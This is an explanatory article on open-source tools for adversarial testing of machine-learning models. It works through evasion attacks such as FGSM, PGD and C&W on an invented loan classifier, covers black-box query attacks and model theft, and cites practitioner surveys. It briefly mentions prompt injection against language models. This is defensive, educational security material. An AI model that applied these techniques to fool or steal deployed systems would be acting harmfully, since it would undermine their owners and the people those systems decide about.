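# Open-source tools for testing machine-learning models against attack: cleverhans, secml, and tests for model theft and privacy leaks

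## What these tools test, and why developers asked for them

Adversarial testing libraries let developers attack their own machine-learning models and measure how often the attacks succeed. The best-known open-source ones are cleverhans, secml, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). At first they covered one kind of attack, in which someone alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. An attacker may also want to copy the model, reconstruct some of its training data, or find out whether a particular person's record was in that data. Tests for these attacks came later, and their coverage is still patchy.

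### A classifier in miniature

Many of these tests target classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Take a small invented one that a lender might use. Each input is a loan application with three features, all scaled to run from 0 to 1: income (x₁), existing debt (x₂) and time in the current job (x₃). The model computes

z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 0.5

and turns z into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The score is an estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay. If p is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when z is at least 0, the model outputs the label "approve"; otherwise it outputs "refuse". The numbers 2, −3, 1 and 0.5 are the model's parameters. An applicant with the features (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) gets z = 1, a score of 0.73 and an approval.

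Training sets the parameters. The developer collects past applications with known outcomes and picks a loss function, which measures how wrong each score is. For a model like this, the loss is usually −ln p if the applicant repaid and −ln(1 − p) if not, where p is the score. For an applicant who repaid, a score of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31, while a score of 0.99 gives a loss of only 0.01. Training then repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. It finds that direction from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases.

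If the parameters are held fixed, the same calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each input feature. For the applicant above, assuming "approve" is the right answer, those slopes are −0.54, 0.81 and −0.27. Debt has the steepest slope, so a small rise in debt pushes the model towards a wrong answer faster than an equal change in any other feature. Anyone who can compute these slopes knows which feature to change first and in which direction. An image classifier has the same structure, with thousands of features and often millions of parameters.

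### Four things an attacker may want

In an evasion attack, someone feeds a trained model adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make the model get them wrong. For example, a loan applicant who should be refused might move a little debt into a relative's name so that the lender's model approves the loan, even though the applicant is no more likely to repay it.

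A rival lender may want the model itself. In model extraction, also called model stealing, an attacker queries a model and uses its outputs to build a copy, avoiding the cost of collecting data and training.

In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a trained model to recover information about its training data, such as a typical face for a class or a hidden attribute of a person. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) gives the example of reconstructing recognisable images of individuals from a facial recognition model.

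Membership inference reveals the least to an attacker, only whether a given record was in the training data. That can still do harm. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was used also learns that person's diagnosis.

In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or its labels, whereas these four attacks target a finished model.

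Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) groups extraction, inversion and membership inference as "oracle attacks", because in all three the adversary studies pairs of inputs and outputs. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses "extraction" only for working out design choices inside a model, and "stealing" for copying it. When a tool's documentation mentions extraction tests, it therefore helps to check which kind of attack they cover.

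Evasion damages a model's integrity, and a tester can measure the damage by counting wrong answers. The other three attacks breach confidentiality, so the tester has to measure how much an outsider has learned, which is harder to express as one number.

### How much the attacker can see

Testers usually sort attacks by access to the model. With white-box access, the tester can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs, which may be scores or just a label. Access is closer to a scale than to two separate categories. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists eleven kinds. The highest level is access to the whole pipeline, including the training data and the algorithm. Lower levels include, in descending order, access to the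 exact model, queries that return scores, queries that return only a decision, and a dataset that resembles the training data, with no access to the target itself. The paper lists the attacker's knowledge separately, such as knowing that a product runs on a certain public model.

A black-box attack generally takes far more queries when the model returns only labels instead of scores. Suppose the lender's website displays scores. Raising income from 0.60 to 0.61 lifts the example applicant's score from 0.731 to 0.735, and dividing the change in score by the change in income gives a good estimate of the slope. Repeating this for the other two features gives the attacker an approximate gradient without access to the model's parameters. If the website displays only "approve", the same probe returns "approve" twice and the attacker learns almost nothing. They have to keep changing the application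 until the answer flips, and learn from where that happens. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing such risks, therefore lists "score-based" and "decision-based" attacks separately.

An open-weight model inside a closed product is a harder case, because customers see only the interface but anyone can download the model's parameters. An attacker who recognises the model can compute exact gradients on their own machine. If the company uses the model unchanged, the attacker effectively has white-box access to it. If the company fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains it further on its own data, the public version is similar to the target but not identical. In either case, the attacker still can't see any filters around the model. This situation is probably common. Of the 271 practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed between April and July 2023, 48.1% said they fine-tuned models from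 third parties, though not every such model is public.

An attacker can also train a surrogate model, a stand-in that they control. They use the surrogate's gradients to craft adversarial examples, then send those to the target, hoping to fool it too. The attack relies on gradients but is still black-box, because the term refers to access to the target. It may need little access even to the target's outputs, since the attacker can prepare all the examples before sending the first query.

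In the same 2023 survey, 32.8% of respondents let third parties send queries and see the outputs, and 25.1% gave them no access at all. The conditions for white-box evasion held for 4.1% of respondents, and those for black-box evasion held for 34.6%. About 15% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. Only 4.8% set a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range that attacks needed in most of the black-box evasion papers in the comparison. The survey answers are self-reported and cover only the access channels that respondents knew about.

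A developer testing their own model has white-box access, including access to its gradients, but the typical attacker does not have those gradients. Microsoft's in-house red team reported in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better, partly because the model was usually one component of a larger system with other weak points.

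### The 2020 interviews

The best-known account of what developers wanted from such tools comes from Microsoft. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. The sample leaned heavily towards cybersecurity, healthcare, government and finance, and included no startups.

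Only five of these organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were prepared to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, more worried about phishing and malware, said the subject "looks futuristic". Many analysts wrongly assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already hardened against attack.

The paper's introduction reports that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Its results table leaves out three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer when asked whether they secured their machine-learning systems at all. Of the other 25 organisations, 22 said no and three said yes. The two counts are consistent if the introduction includes the three government bodies among those lacking tools.

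The interviewers also asked which single attack would hurt the organisation most. Ten organisations named poisoning, six model stealing, four model inversion, four a backdoored model (one with a hidden trigger), three membership inference and two adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, such as doctored road signs, perhaps because none of them made cars or drones. The votes add up to 29, although the paper counts 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack. The paper's breakdown of organisations by type also adds up to 29, so the headcount may be wrong, but the discrepancy is too small to change the ranking.

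Siva Kumar and colleagues credited cleverhans, secml and ART with "a certain degree" of white-box and black-box dynamic testing, which finds faults by running the model. They left static analysis, which finds faults by reading code without running it, to future research, along with extending dynamic testing to model stealing, model inversion and membership inference. They do not connect this to the votes, but those three attacks received 13 votes, while the one the libraries were built around received two. A year later Bitton and colleagues described cleverhans, ART, Foolbox and secml as "focusing solely" on finding adversarial examples and measuring their effect.

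The votes are an imperfect guide to what tools should do, because they record which attack would do the most damage, and a ruinous attack may still be unlikely. With 28 organisations, a gap of one or two votes is also too small to be meaningful.

### What later surveys found

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, again found that poisoning was the most feared attack. When asked about pressing security worries before any attacks were described, though, hardly any of them named one. Seven answers mentioned poisoning, three evasion and one model stealing, while 35 mentioned ordinary security problems such as access control.

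People who took membership inference seriously mostly feared a data breach, and those who took model stealing seriously feared for their intellectual property. People who dismissed model stealing often said that it did not apply to how they used their model, or that outsiders could not query the model. The second reason would no longer hold if the company opened an interface to outsiders.

The same survey offers weak evidence in the libraries' favour. Only five respondents described an actual attack on machine learning; three described evasion, two described poisoning, and none described theft, inversion or membership inference. However, two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents themselves doubted were intentional. Theft and privacy attacks may also be harder to notice, because they leave the model working normally.

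Evasion also ranks low in newer surveys, far behind privacy worries. Kakkad and colleagues modelled their study on the Microsoft interviews but had only 12 participants, at least some of them recruited in 2023. Of the eight they asked about neural networks, five thought of poisoning, two of altered inputs and one of reverse engineering. In July 2024 Microsoft polled 409 decision makers at large US companies for *Accelerate AI Transformation with Strong Security*. Among companies developing generative AI, 60% worried about data leaks, 23% about poisoning, 22% about adversarial prompts and 20% about model theft. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports on a survey that Google paid for and helped to write. Of its 300 respondents, 52% named data exposure as their top concern, 12% a compromised model and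 10% poisoning.

Those data-leak figures are evidence that companies care a great deal about the outcome that privacy tests look for. But adding them to the 2020 votes for inversion and membership inference would be a mistake, because data can also leak without an attack on a model's parameters or outputs, as when an employee pastes a customer file into a chatbot.

The new threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Participants in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) picked prompt injection, poisoning and the disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable threats revealed by the methods they tried. Prompt injection has its own tools. *AVISE* (2026) lists garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Purple Llama for language models, and includes ART among the tools for a wider range of systems.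 It finds that existing tools work within their own scope but leave gaps between them.

Preparedness may have improved since 2020, but not by much. In the UK government's 2024 *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, 47% of businesses using AI had no security practices specific to it, and another 13% were unsure. *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*, a May 2026 article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, reports that around 25% of businesses and charities using, adopting or considering AI had any practices for managing its risks. These populations are too different from Microsoft's 28 organisations, and from each other, to establish a trend.

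Most research on attacks also still concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025). Habit is probably part of the reason, but evasion is also easier to turn into a standard test. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) points out that researchers have agreed on clear threat models for evasion, meaning statements of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. For model stealing, they had neither an agreed threat model nor an accepted way to evaluate an attack, so developers of testing libraries have much less to implement.

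## White-box tests: using the model's gradients to find its errors

With white-box access, a tester can use the slopes of the loss to search for the most damaging small change. The evasion attacks in cleverhans and similar libraries treat this search as an optimisation problem. Take an input x with the correct label y, and call the change δ. The attack has to

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

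where L is the loss, ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change in a chosen norm, and ε is the perturbation budget. Every feature must also stay within its valid range, such as 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the model no longer gives x + δ the label y.

The attack uses the loss because the model's predicted label stays the same under most small changes to the input, so it has no useful gradient. A higher loss makes a wrong label more likely but doesn't guarantee one. In a targeted attack, the tester wants a particular wrong label, so the attack minimises the loss for that label instead.

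Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define robust accuracy as the share of test inputs for which no successful change exists within the budget. Nobody can check every possible change, so testers run several strong attacks and measure the share of inputs that the model still gets right. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the model fail on more of them.

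### What each norm allows

A norm measures the size of a list of changes as a single number. In an image, the features are the colour values of the pixels. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and testers rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 features.

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one feature. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker may shift every colour value in the picture by up to 8 levels out of 255, a change that looks like faint noise.

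The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With a budget of 0.5, also common on CIFAR-10, an attacker could change one colour value by half its range or all 3,072 values by about 2 levels each. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker with an L1 budget can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts the changed features and ignores how much each one changed. On images, testers often count whole pixels instead of colour values. A small L0 budget therefore lets an attack change a few pixels drastically while leaving the rest untouched. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), an attack that altered 50 pixels cut the robust accuracy of two image classifiers trained to resist attack to below 8%. The images came from ImageNet, a collection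 of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a standard ImageNet input has about 50,000 pixels.

For images, a small perturbation norm is a rough proxy for a change that a person would not notice. It has no such meaning for a loan application, so the tester has to choose epsilon by asking how far an applicant could plausibly change or misreport each feature. Using a single epsilon for all features may make little sense.

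### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Suppose the lender retrains its model, and the new parameters give the score

s = 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.5,

where a, b and c are the same features as before: income, existing debt and time in the current job. The cut-off is still 0, with class 1 (approve) at or above it and class 0 (refuse) below. An applicant at (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) has a score of 0.4 and gets class 1. Assume that this is the right answer. A real applicant would hardly try to get refused, but a tester counts errors in both directions, and the arithmetic is the same.

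The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes one move:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, as +1 or −1, so every feature moves by exactly epsilon. In the example, the loss rises when the score falls, so the attack lowers a and c, which push the score up, and raises b, which pushes it down. With an epsilon of 0.15, the applicant's features become (0.45, 0.55, 0.05), the score becomes −0.125, and the model outputs class 0.

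*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) prints this formula without the sign function, which would make it a different and weaker attack. At the example point, the gradient of the loss is about (−0.80, 0.40, −0.20). Adding 0.15 times that gradient moves the applicant only to (0.48, 0.46, 0.17), where the score is 0.08 and the answer is still class 1. The omission would matter even more for a model that is very confident in the right answer, because the gradient of its loss is then close to zero.

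Under an L-infinity limit, the most effective attack on this model moves every feature by the full amount, because the effects add up. The score falls by (2 + 1 + 0.5) × ε = 3.5ε, so the smallest ε that can bring it from 0.4 to zero is 0.4/3.5, or about 0.114. The best strategy is different under other norms, as the table shows. Each change listed there brings the score to exactly zero, and the label flips just beyond that.

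| Norm | Smallest sufficient change | How to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 feature | Lower a by 0.2 |
| L1 | 0.2 | Lower a by 0.2, because a has the steepest slope |
| L2 | 0.4/√5.25 ≈ 0.175 | Move each feature in proportion to its slope: a by −0.152, b by +0.076, c by −0.038 |
| L-infinity | 0.4/3.5 ≈ 0.114 | Move all three features by 0.114 |

The same addition helps explain why such faint noise can fool an image classifier. In a linear model with 3,072 features and an average absolute slope of only 0.01, shifting one feature by 8/255 barely changes the score, but shifting all of them by that amount in the worst direction changes it by almost 1.

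### Why a deep network needs several steps

Measuring the gradient once is enough for a linear model, because it is the same at every input. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input changes, so a long step in the direction that looked best at the start can fail to reach an input the model gets wrong.

Adding one term to the lender's model, 4 × max(0, b − 0.5), shows this. Many neural networks consist largely of units with this shape, which output zero up to some threshold and then rise. At the applicant's starting value of b = 0.4, the new term is zero, so the score and slopes are unchanged and FGSM again moves the applicant to (0.45, 0.55, 0.05). At b = 0.55, however, the term adds 0.2 to the score, bringing it to 0.075, and the attack fails.

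The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step moves a feature more than epsilon from its original value, the attack clips it back to that limit. With steps of 0.03, the first four steps raise b to 0.52. There the slope of the score with respect to b changes from −1 to +3, so the fifth step lowers b to 0.49. After that step, a is 0.45 and c is 0.05. The score is now −0.065, which puts the input in class 0, so the attack succeeds with the same epsilon of 0.15.

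Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in nearly the same way. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write each step as

δ ← project(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y))),

where α is the step size. "Project" means moving δ back to the nearest point within the budget, which for L-infinity is the same clipping as in BIM. The word "descent" is confusing, since the loss goes up. The attack descends on the negative of the loss.

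PGD adds a random start by moving the input to a random point within the budget before the first step. The tester can repeat the run from several such points and keep the best result. This can help on a deep network, where the loss may have many separate peaks inside the allowed region and each run climbs towards one of them. On the original linear model, every start leads to the same corner given enough steps, so restarts would not improve the result.

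The tester must choose the step size and the number of steps. Bartoldson and colleagues used 10 steps of 2/255 during training, enough to cross the full width of the allowed range (16/255), and 40 steps for most of their measurements. Some later attacks compute the steps differently. The momentum iterative method, for instance, carries part of the direction of earlier steps into each new one. According to Papernot and colleagues, a version of it won both attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS conference.

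### Attacks that look for the smallest change

FGSM, BIM and PGD try to increase the model's loss as much as possible within a fixed budget for changing the input. Other attacks have no set budget and look for the smallest change that produces an error. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) calls the two families FixedBudget and MinNorm.

DeepFool is a smallest-change attack for the L2 norm. It treats the model as if it were linear around the current input, calculates where the nearest boundary between classes would be, and steps to it. On the lender's linear model this takes one step: the attack divides the score, 0.4, by the sum of the squared slopes, 5.25, and moves each feature by that amount times its slope, in the direction that lowers the score. This puts the applicant on the boundary at (0.448, 0.476, 0.162), which is 0.175 from the starting point. A deep network has a curved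 boundary for every rival class, so DeepFool estimates the distance to each, steps towards the closest and repeats until the label changes. Because it always steps towards the closest boundary, the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the model gives.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) puts the size of the change and the success of the attack into one sum and minimises it:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ).

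The function f is zero or less exactly when the model gets the altered input wrong. The constant c sets how much weight success gets relative to the size of the change. In the example, f can be the score itself, with negative scores counted as zero. If c is below about 0.15, the best solution leaves the applicant in class 1, because moving further would increase the first term more than it would reduce the second. Above that value, the best solution lies on the boundary, at the same point that DeepFool found. Nobody knows the right value of c for a deep network in advance, so the attack runs a binary search, solving the whole problem again for each value. It also rewrites the features in terms of new variables that keep them within the valid range, which removes the need for clipping.

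This makes C&W strong but slow. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (2018) reports that it was about 15 times slower than FGSM on CIFAR-10. Testers can save time by fixing c. They can also raise a "confidence" setting, which makes the attack continue until the wrong class leads by a chosen margin.

The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) keeps the L0 norm, the number of changed features, low. The tester picks a target class. For each feature, the attack computes how fast the target class's output would rise if the feature increased, and how fast the combined outputs of the other classes would fall. If the target's output would fall or the others' combined outputs would rise, the feature scores zero. Otherwise its score is the product of the two rates. The attack increases the feature with the highest score and repeats these steps until the model outputs the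 target class or the attack reaches a limit on changed features.

With class 0 as the target, only debt has a positive score in the lender's linear model, because raising income or time in the job would help the applicant. JSMA therefore raises debt, b, and the label flips once b passes 0.8, an increase of 0.4. Lowering income by half that amount would also have flipped the label, but the rule in the cleverhans report only allows increases. The cleverhans code also picks features in pairs, which this simplified version leaves out.

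A fixed-budget attack measures robust accuracy at one epsilon, while a smallest-change attack gives a distance for every input. The developer can use those distances to calculate robust accuracy at any epsilon, since it is the share of inputs whose distance is larger than epsilon. Plotting robust accuracy against epsilon shows whether a model fails gradually or collapses just past the epsilon its developer tested. A fixed-budget attack can produce the same curve, but the tester has to repeat it at many values of epsilon.

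Cinà and colleagues used that repetition to compare both families on one scale. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image models, allowing each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. An attack scored 100% if it always found a change as small as the smallest found by any attack in the study. On CIFAR-10, under the L-infinity norm, a version of PGD that adapts its step size (APGD) scored more than 97%, the best BIM implementation 94.6%, FGSM 62.9%, and a version of DeepFool 46.8%. FGSM took about 8 seconds and BIM nearly 700, so FGSM is useful as a first check. But passing a test with FGSM alone is little evidence that a model would withstand an attack that takes more steps.

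The older attacks are still in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it with FGSM, PGD at 20 and 100 steps, C&W and AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, including modified versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. It has become the standard way to measure robust accuracy on images.

### Training a model on its own adversarial examples

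The same attacks also serve as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is still learning and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. Bartoldson and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and δ has to stay within the budget. The inner part is the attack. The outer part is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the worst version of each input that the attack could find.

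For the loan applicant above, ordinary training would use the loss at a score of 0.4, which is 0.51. Adversarial training with an epsilon of 0.15 uses the loss at the attacked score of −0.125, which is 0.76. On a linear model, the attack always lowers a class 1 applicant's score by epsilon times the sum of the absolute slopes. Training can therefore reduce the loss either by raising such applicants' scores or by shrinking the slopes that the attacker exploits.

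The developer has to generate new adversarial examples at every training step because each parameter update changes which inputs fool the model. Implementations differ in how much of the original data they keep. The cleverhans version averages the loss on the original inputs with the loss on the altered ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which brought the method to ImageNet, replaced some images in each batch with adversarial versions and recommended drawing epsilon at random for each training example.

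The main practical obstacle to adversarial training is the amount of computation it needs. Every attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) gives the rule of thumb that training takes the normal time multiplied by the number of attack steps. Its ImageNet experiments ran on 53 machines in parallel. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one. Training on a one-step attack takes much less, but early ImageNet experiments found that it protected a model only against other one-step attacks. C&W is generally too slow for adversarial training.

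### How robust the best image models are

The best-known leaderboard is *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, which tests published models with AutoAttack and also accepts results from stronger attacks tailored to a particular model. In its tables, a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier gets 94.78% of unaltered test images right but 0% under an L-infinity attack at 8/255, and a normally trained ImageNet classifier falls from 76.52% to 0% at 4/255. The most robust models in each table do much better, and nearly all of them rely on adversarial training.

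| Test | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports robust accuracies of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet for the leading models, while RobustBench lists the same two models at 73.10% and 58.92%. Bunzel used only the AutoAttack results, so the difference probably comes from later, stronger attacks. If so, the lower figures are the better estimates, because accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues show the same effect in a demonstration on 50 test images, where one model's accuracy was 58% under PGD but 52% under two of AutoAttack's stronger variants.

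These figures are slightly out of date. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, as Bunzel points out, and some researchers have since reported higher accuracy under attack. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. That result does not belong in the table because the abstract does not give the norm or the budget (epsilon), and halving epsilon could easily account for a gap of that size.

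Making a model robust also reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on these images than normally trained models with the same architecture.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been steady but slow. The best RobustBench entry from 2019 scores 59.53%, the best from 2020 scores 65.87% and the best from 2024 scores 73.71%. Much of the recent gain came from bigger models and from training on images made by image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the current leader on 300 million generated images, whereas CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues ask whether some of the apparent gain comes from generated images that closely resemble the test images. If so, the top scores overstate how robust these models would be on new images.

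More computing power alone is unlikely to close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and fitted curves to the results, which level off at around 90%. They also showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that humans would score about 90% too. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The human study was small, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target when attacks can change images this much, because some of the "errors" are reasonable answers. Even matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations with current methods, or by their estimate some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

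Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why the problem is so hard to fix. They sampled images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat", including many that look like pure noise to a person, and measured how many independent directions those images vary in. For a normal CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A set that spreads in almost every direction fills so much of the space that any picture, such as one of a dog or a truck, lies close to some image that the network would classify as a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose sets had fewer dimensions also had higher robust accuracy. That correlation fits the explanation, but it doesn't show that reducing the number of dimensions would by itself make a network robust.

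## Black-box tests: attacking through queries alone

White-box results may overstate how easily an outsider could fool a model. Black-box tests measure this more directly by querying the target for scores or labels, or by trying adversarial examples made using a surrogate model.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns scores, a tester can estimate its gradient, for example by simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Papernot and colleagues included in cleverhans. The tester picks a small distance h and a direction d, which is a list with a random +1 or −1 for each feature. They query the model at x + hd and at x − hd. They then subtract the second score from the first and divide by 2h to get the slope of the score along d. Multiplying the slope by d gives a crude estimate of the whole gradient, and averaging over several directions improves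 it.

If the lender's website displays s, a tester can estimate the gradient of its linear model, s = 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.5, for the applicant at (0.6, 0.4, 0.2). With h = 0.01 and the direction (1, −1, 1), the two queries return 0.435 and 0.365. The slope is 0.07/0.02 = 3.5, so the estimate is (3.5, −3.5, 3.5). The direction (1, 1, −1) returns 0.405 and 0.395, which gives a slope of 0.5 and an estimate of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The average of the two estimates is (2, −1.5, 1.5), and the true gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). After four queries, every sign is right, but two of the three sizes are wrong. FGSM needs only the signs, so the tester can now lower a and c by 0.15, raise b by 0.15, and get a refusal on the fifth query.

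This was partly luck. The estimate from a single direction has entries of equal size, and their signs are all correct only if the direction's signs all match the gradient's or are all opposite to them. With three features, the chance of that is one in four. The first direction happened to match, while the second gave the wrong signs for debt and time in the job. SPSA also saved no queries here, because four queries, one at the starting point and one per feature, would have given the exact gradient. It becomes useful when a model has too many features to measure one by one.

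Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give a common variant:

estimate = (1/m) · Σ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] · uᵢ

Here f is the gap between the model's highest score and its second highest, each uᵢ is a random direction drawn from a normal distribution, m is the number of directions and μ is a small distance. The attack then takes PGD steps that shrink the gap, and the label changes when the gap closes.

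### Why the cost grows with the number of inputs

Each direction gives one number, but the gradient has one unknown per feature. In an SPSA estimate, the value for a feature is its true slope plus or minus the slopes of all the other features, with random signs. Averaging over more directions slowly cancels this interference. If n features have slopes of equal size, the typical error after m directions is √((n − 1)/m) times that size. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features, it takes about 3,000 directions, or 6,000 queries, to bring the error down to the size of the slope. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values and would need about 300,000 queries for an equally good estimate.

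Real attacks need far fewer queries because a poor estimate is often good enough. In the CIFAR-10 case, an estimate from 50 directions has about 55% of the signs right. On a linear model, a step with those signs lowers the score by only about a tenth as much as a step with the true signs, but the attack can take many steps.

The better attacks also exploit regularities in images. Bandits assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, and it reuses its previous gradient estimate because the gradient usually changes little between steps. *Square Attack* shifts the colours in a randomly placed square, without estimating a gradient, and keeps the change only if the gap between the top two scores shrinks.

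Javeri and colleagues ran several such attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, with a limit of 1,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Norm | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | L-infinity | 99.4% | 112 |
| SignAttack | L-infinity | 99.0% | 230 |
| Bandits | L-infinity | 98.0% | 186 |
| Square Attack | L2 | 87.8% | 466 |
| Bandits | L2 | 82.7% | 546 |
| BruSLeAttack | L0 | 79.8% | 235 |

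The averages leave out failed attacks. Counting each failure as 1,000 queries would raise the L2 figure for Bandits from 546 to 624. The perturbation budgets were also larger than usual, at 0.05 for L-infinity (compared with 8/255, or about 0.03) and 1.0 for L2 (compared with 0.5).

On an ImageNet classifier with the same L-infinity budget, Square Attack succeeded on 99.5% of images and needed 134 queries on average, only 22 more than on CIFAR-10, although the images have nearly 50 times as many inputs. The two classifiers differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that as images get larger, the number of queries needed for a good attack grows much more slowly than the number needed to estimate the gradient accurately. Extra inputs can even help the attacker. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) resized ImageNet pictures and found that attacks failed more often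 on the smaller ones, which fits the earlier arithmetic, in which many tiny changes add up to a large one.

Published results may overstate how well these attacks work. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds that the attacks work less well on commercial cloud services. Preprocessing may be one reason, because a real service resizes or crops an image before classifying it, which can disrupt the attacker's changes. Zheng and colleagues say that most earlier evaluations left this step out.

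A company can also alter the scores it returns. Javeri and colleagues propose a defence that changes the probabilities to point an attacker in a misleading direction. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of Square Attack under L-infinity from 99.4% to 30.7%. But the defence never changes the top label, so it does nothing against an attacker who uses only the labels.

### Attacks that use only labels

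Small changes to an ordinary input rarely flip the label, so a label-only attack starts from an input that the model already gets wrong. That input may look nothing like the original, and the attack moves it closer to the original while keeping the wrong label.

Suppose the lender's website displays only "approve" or "refuse". The tester wants a refused application as close as possible to the approved one at (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), and starts from a clearly refused one at (0.2, 0.8, 0.2). The tester queries the midpoint, (0.4, 0.6, 0.2), and the model refuses it. The model approves the point halfway from there to the original, (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). Two more halvings place the boundary between (0.45, 0.55, 0.2), which the model refuses, and (0.475, 0.525, 0.2), which it approves. Continuing this binary search leads to the boundary at about (0.467, 0.533, 0.2). In the L2 norm, that point is 0.189 from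 the original application. The closest possible point, which DeepFool found using gradients, is 0.175 away.

To get closer to the original input, the attack moves along the boundary. The simplest method tries random moves and keeps those that reduce the distance without changing the label back. Other attacks estimate which way the boundary faces. Even a tiny change at the boundary can flip the label, so each label helps show that direction. The tester probes several random directions, adds up those that lead to an approval and subtracts those that lead to a refusal.

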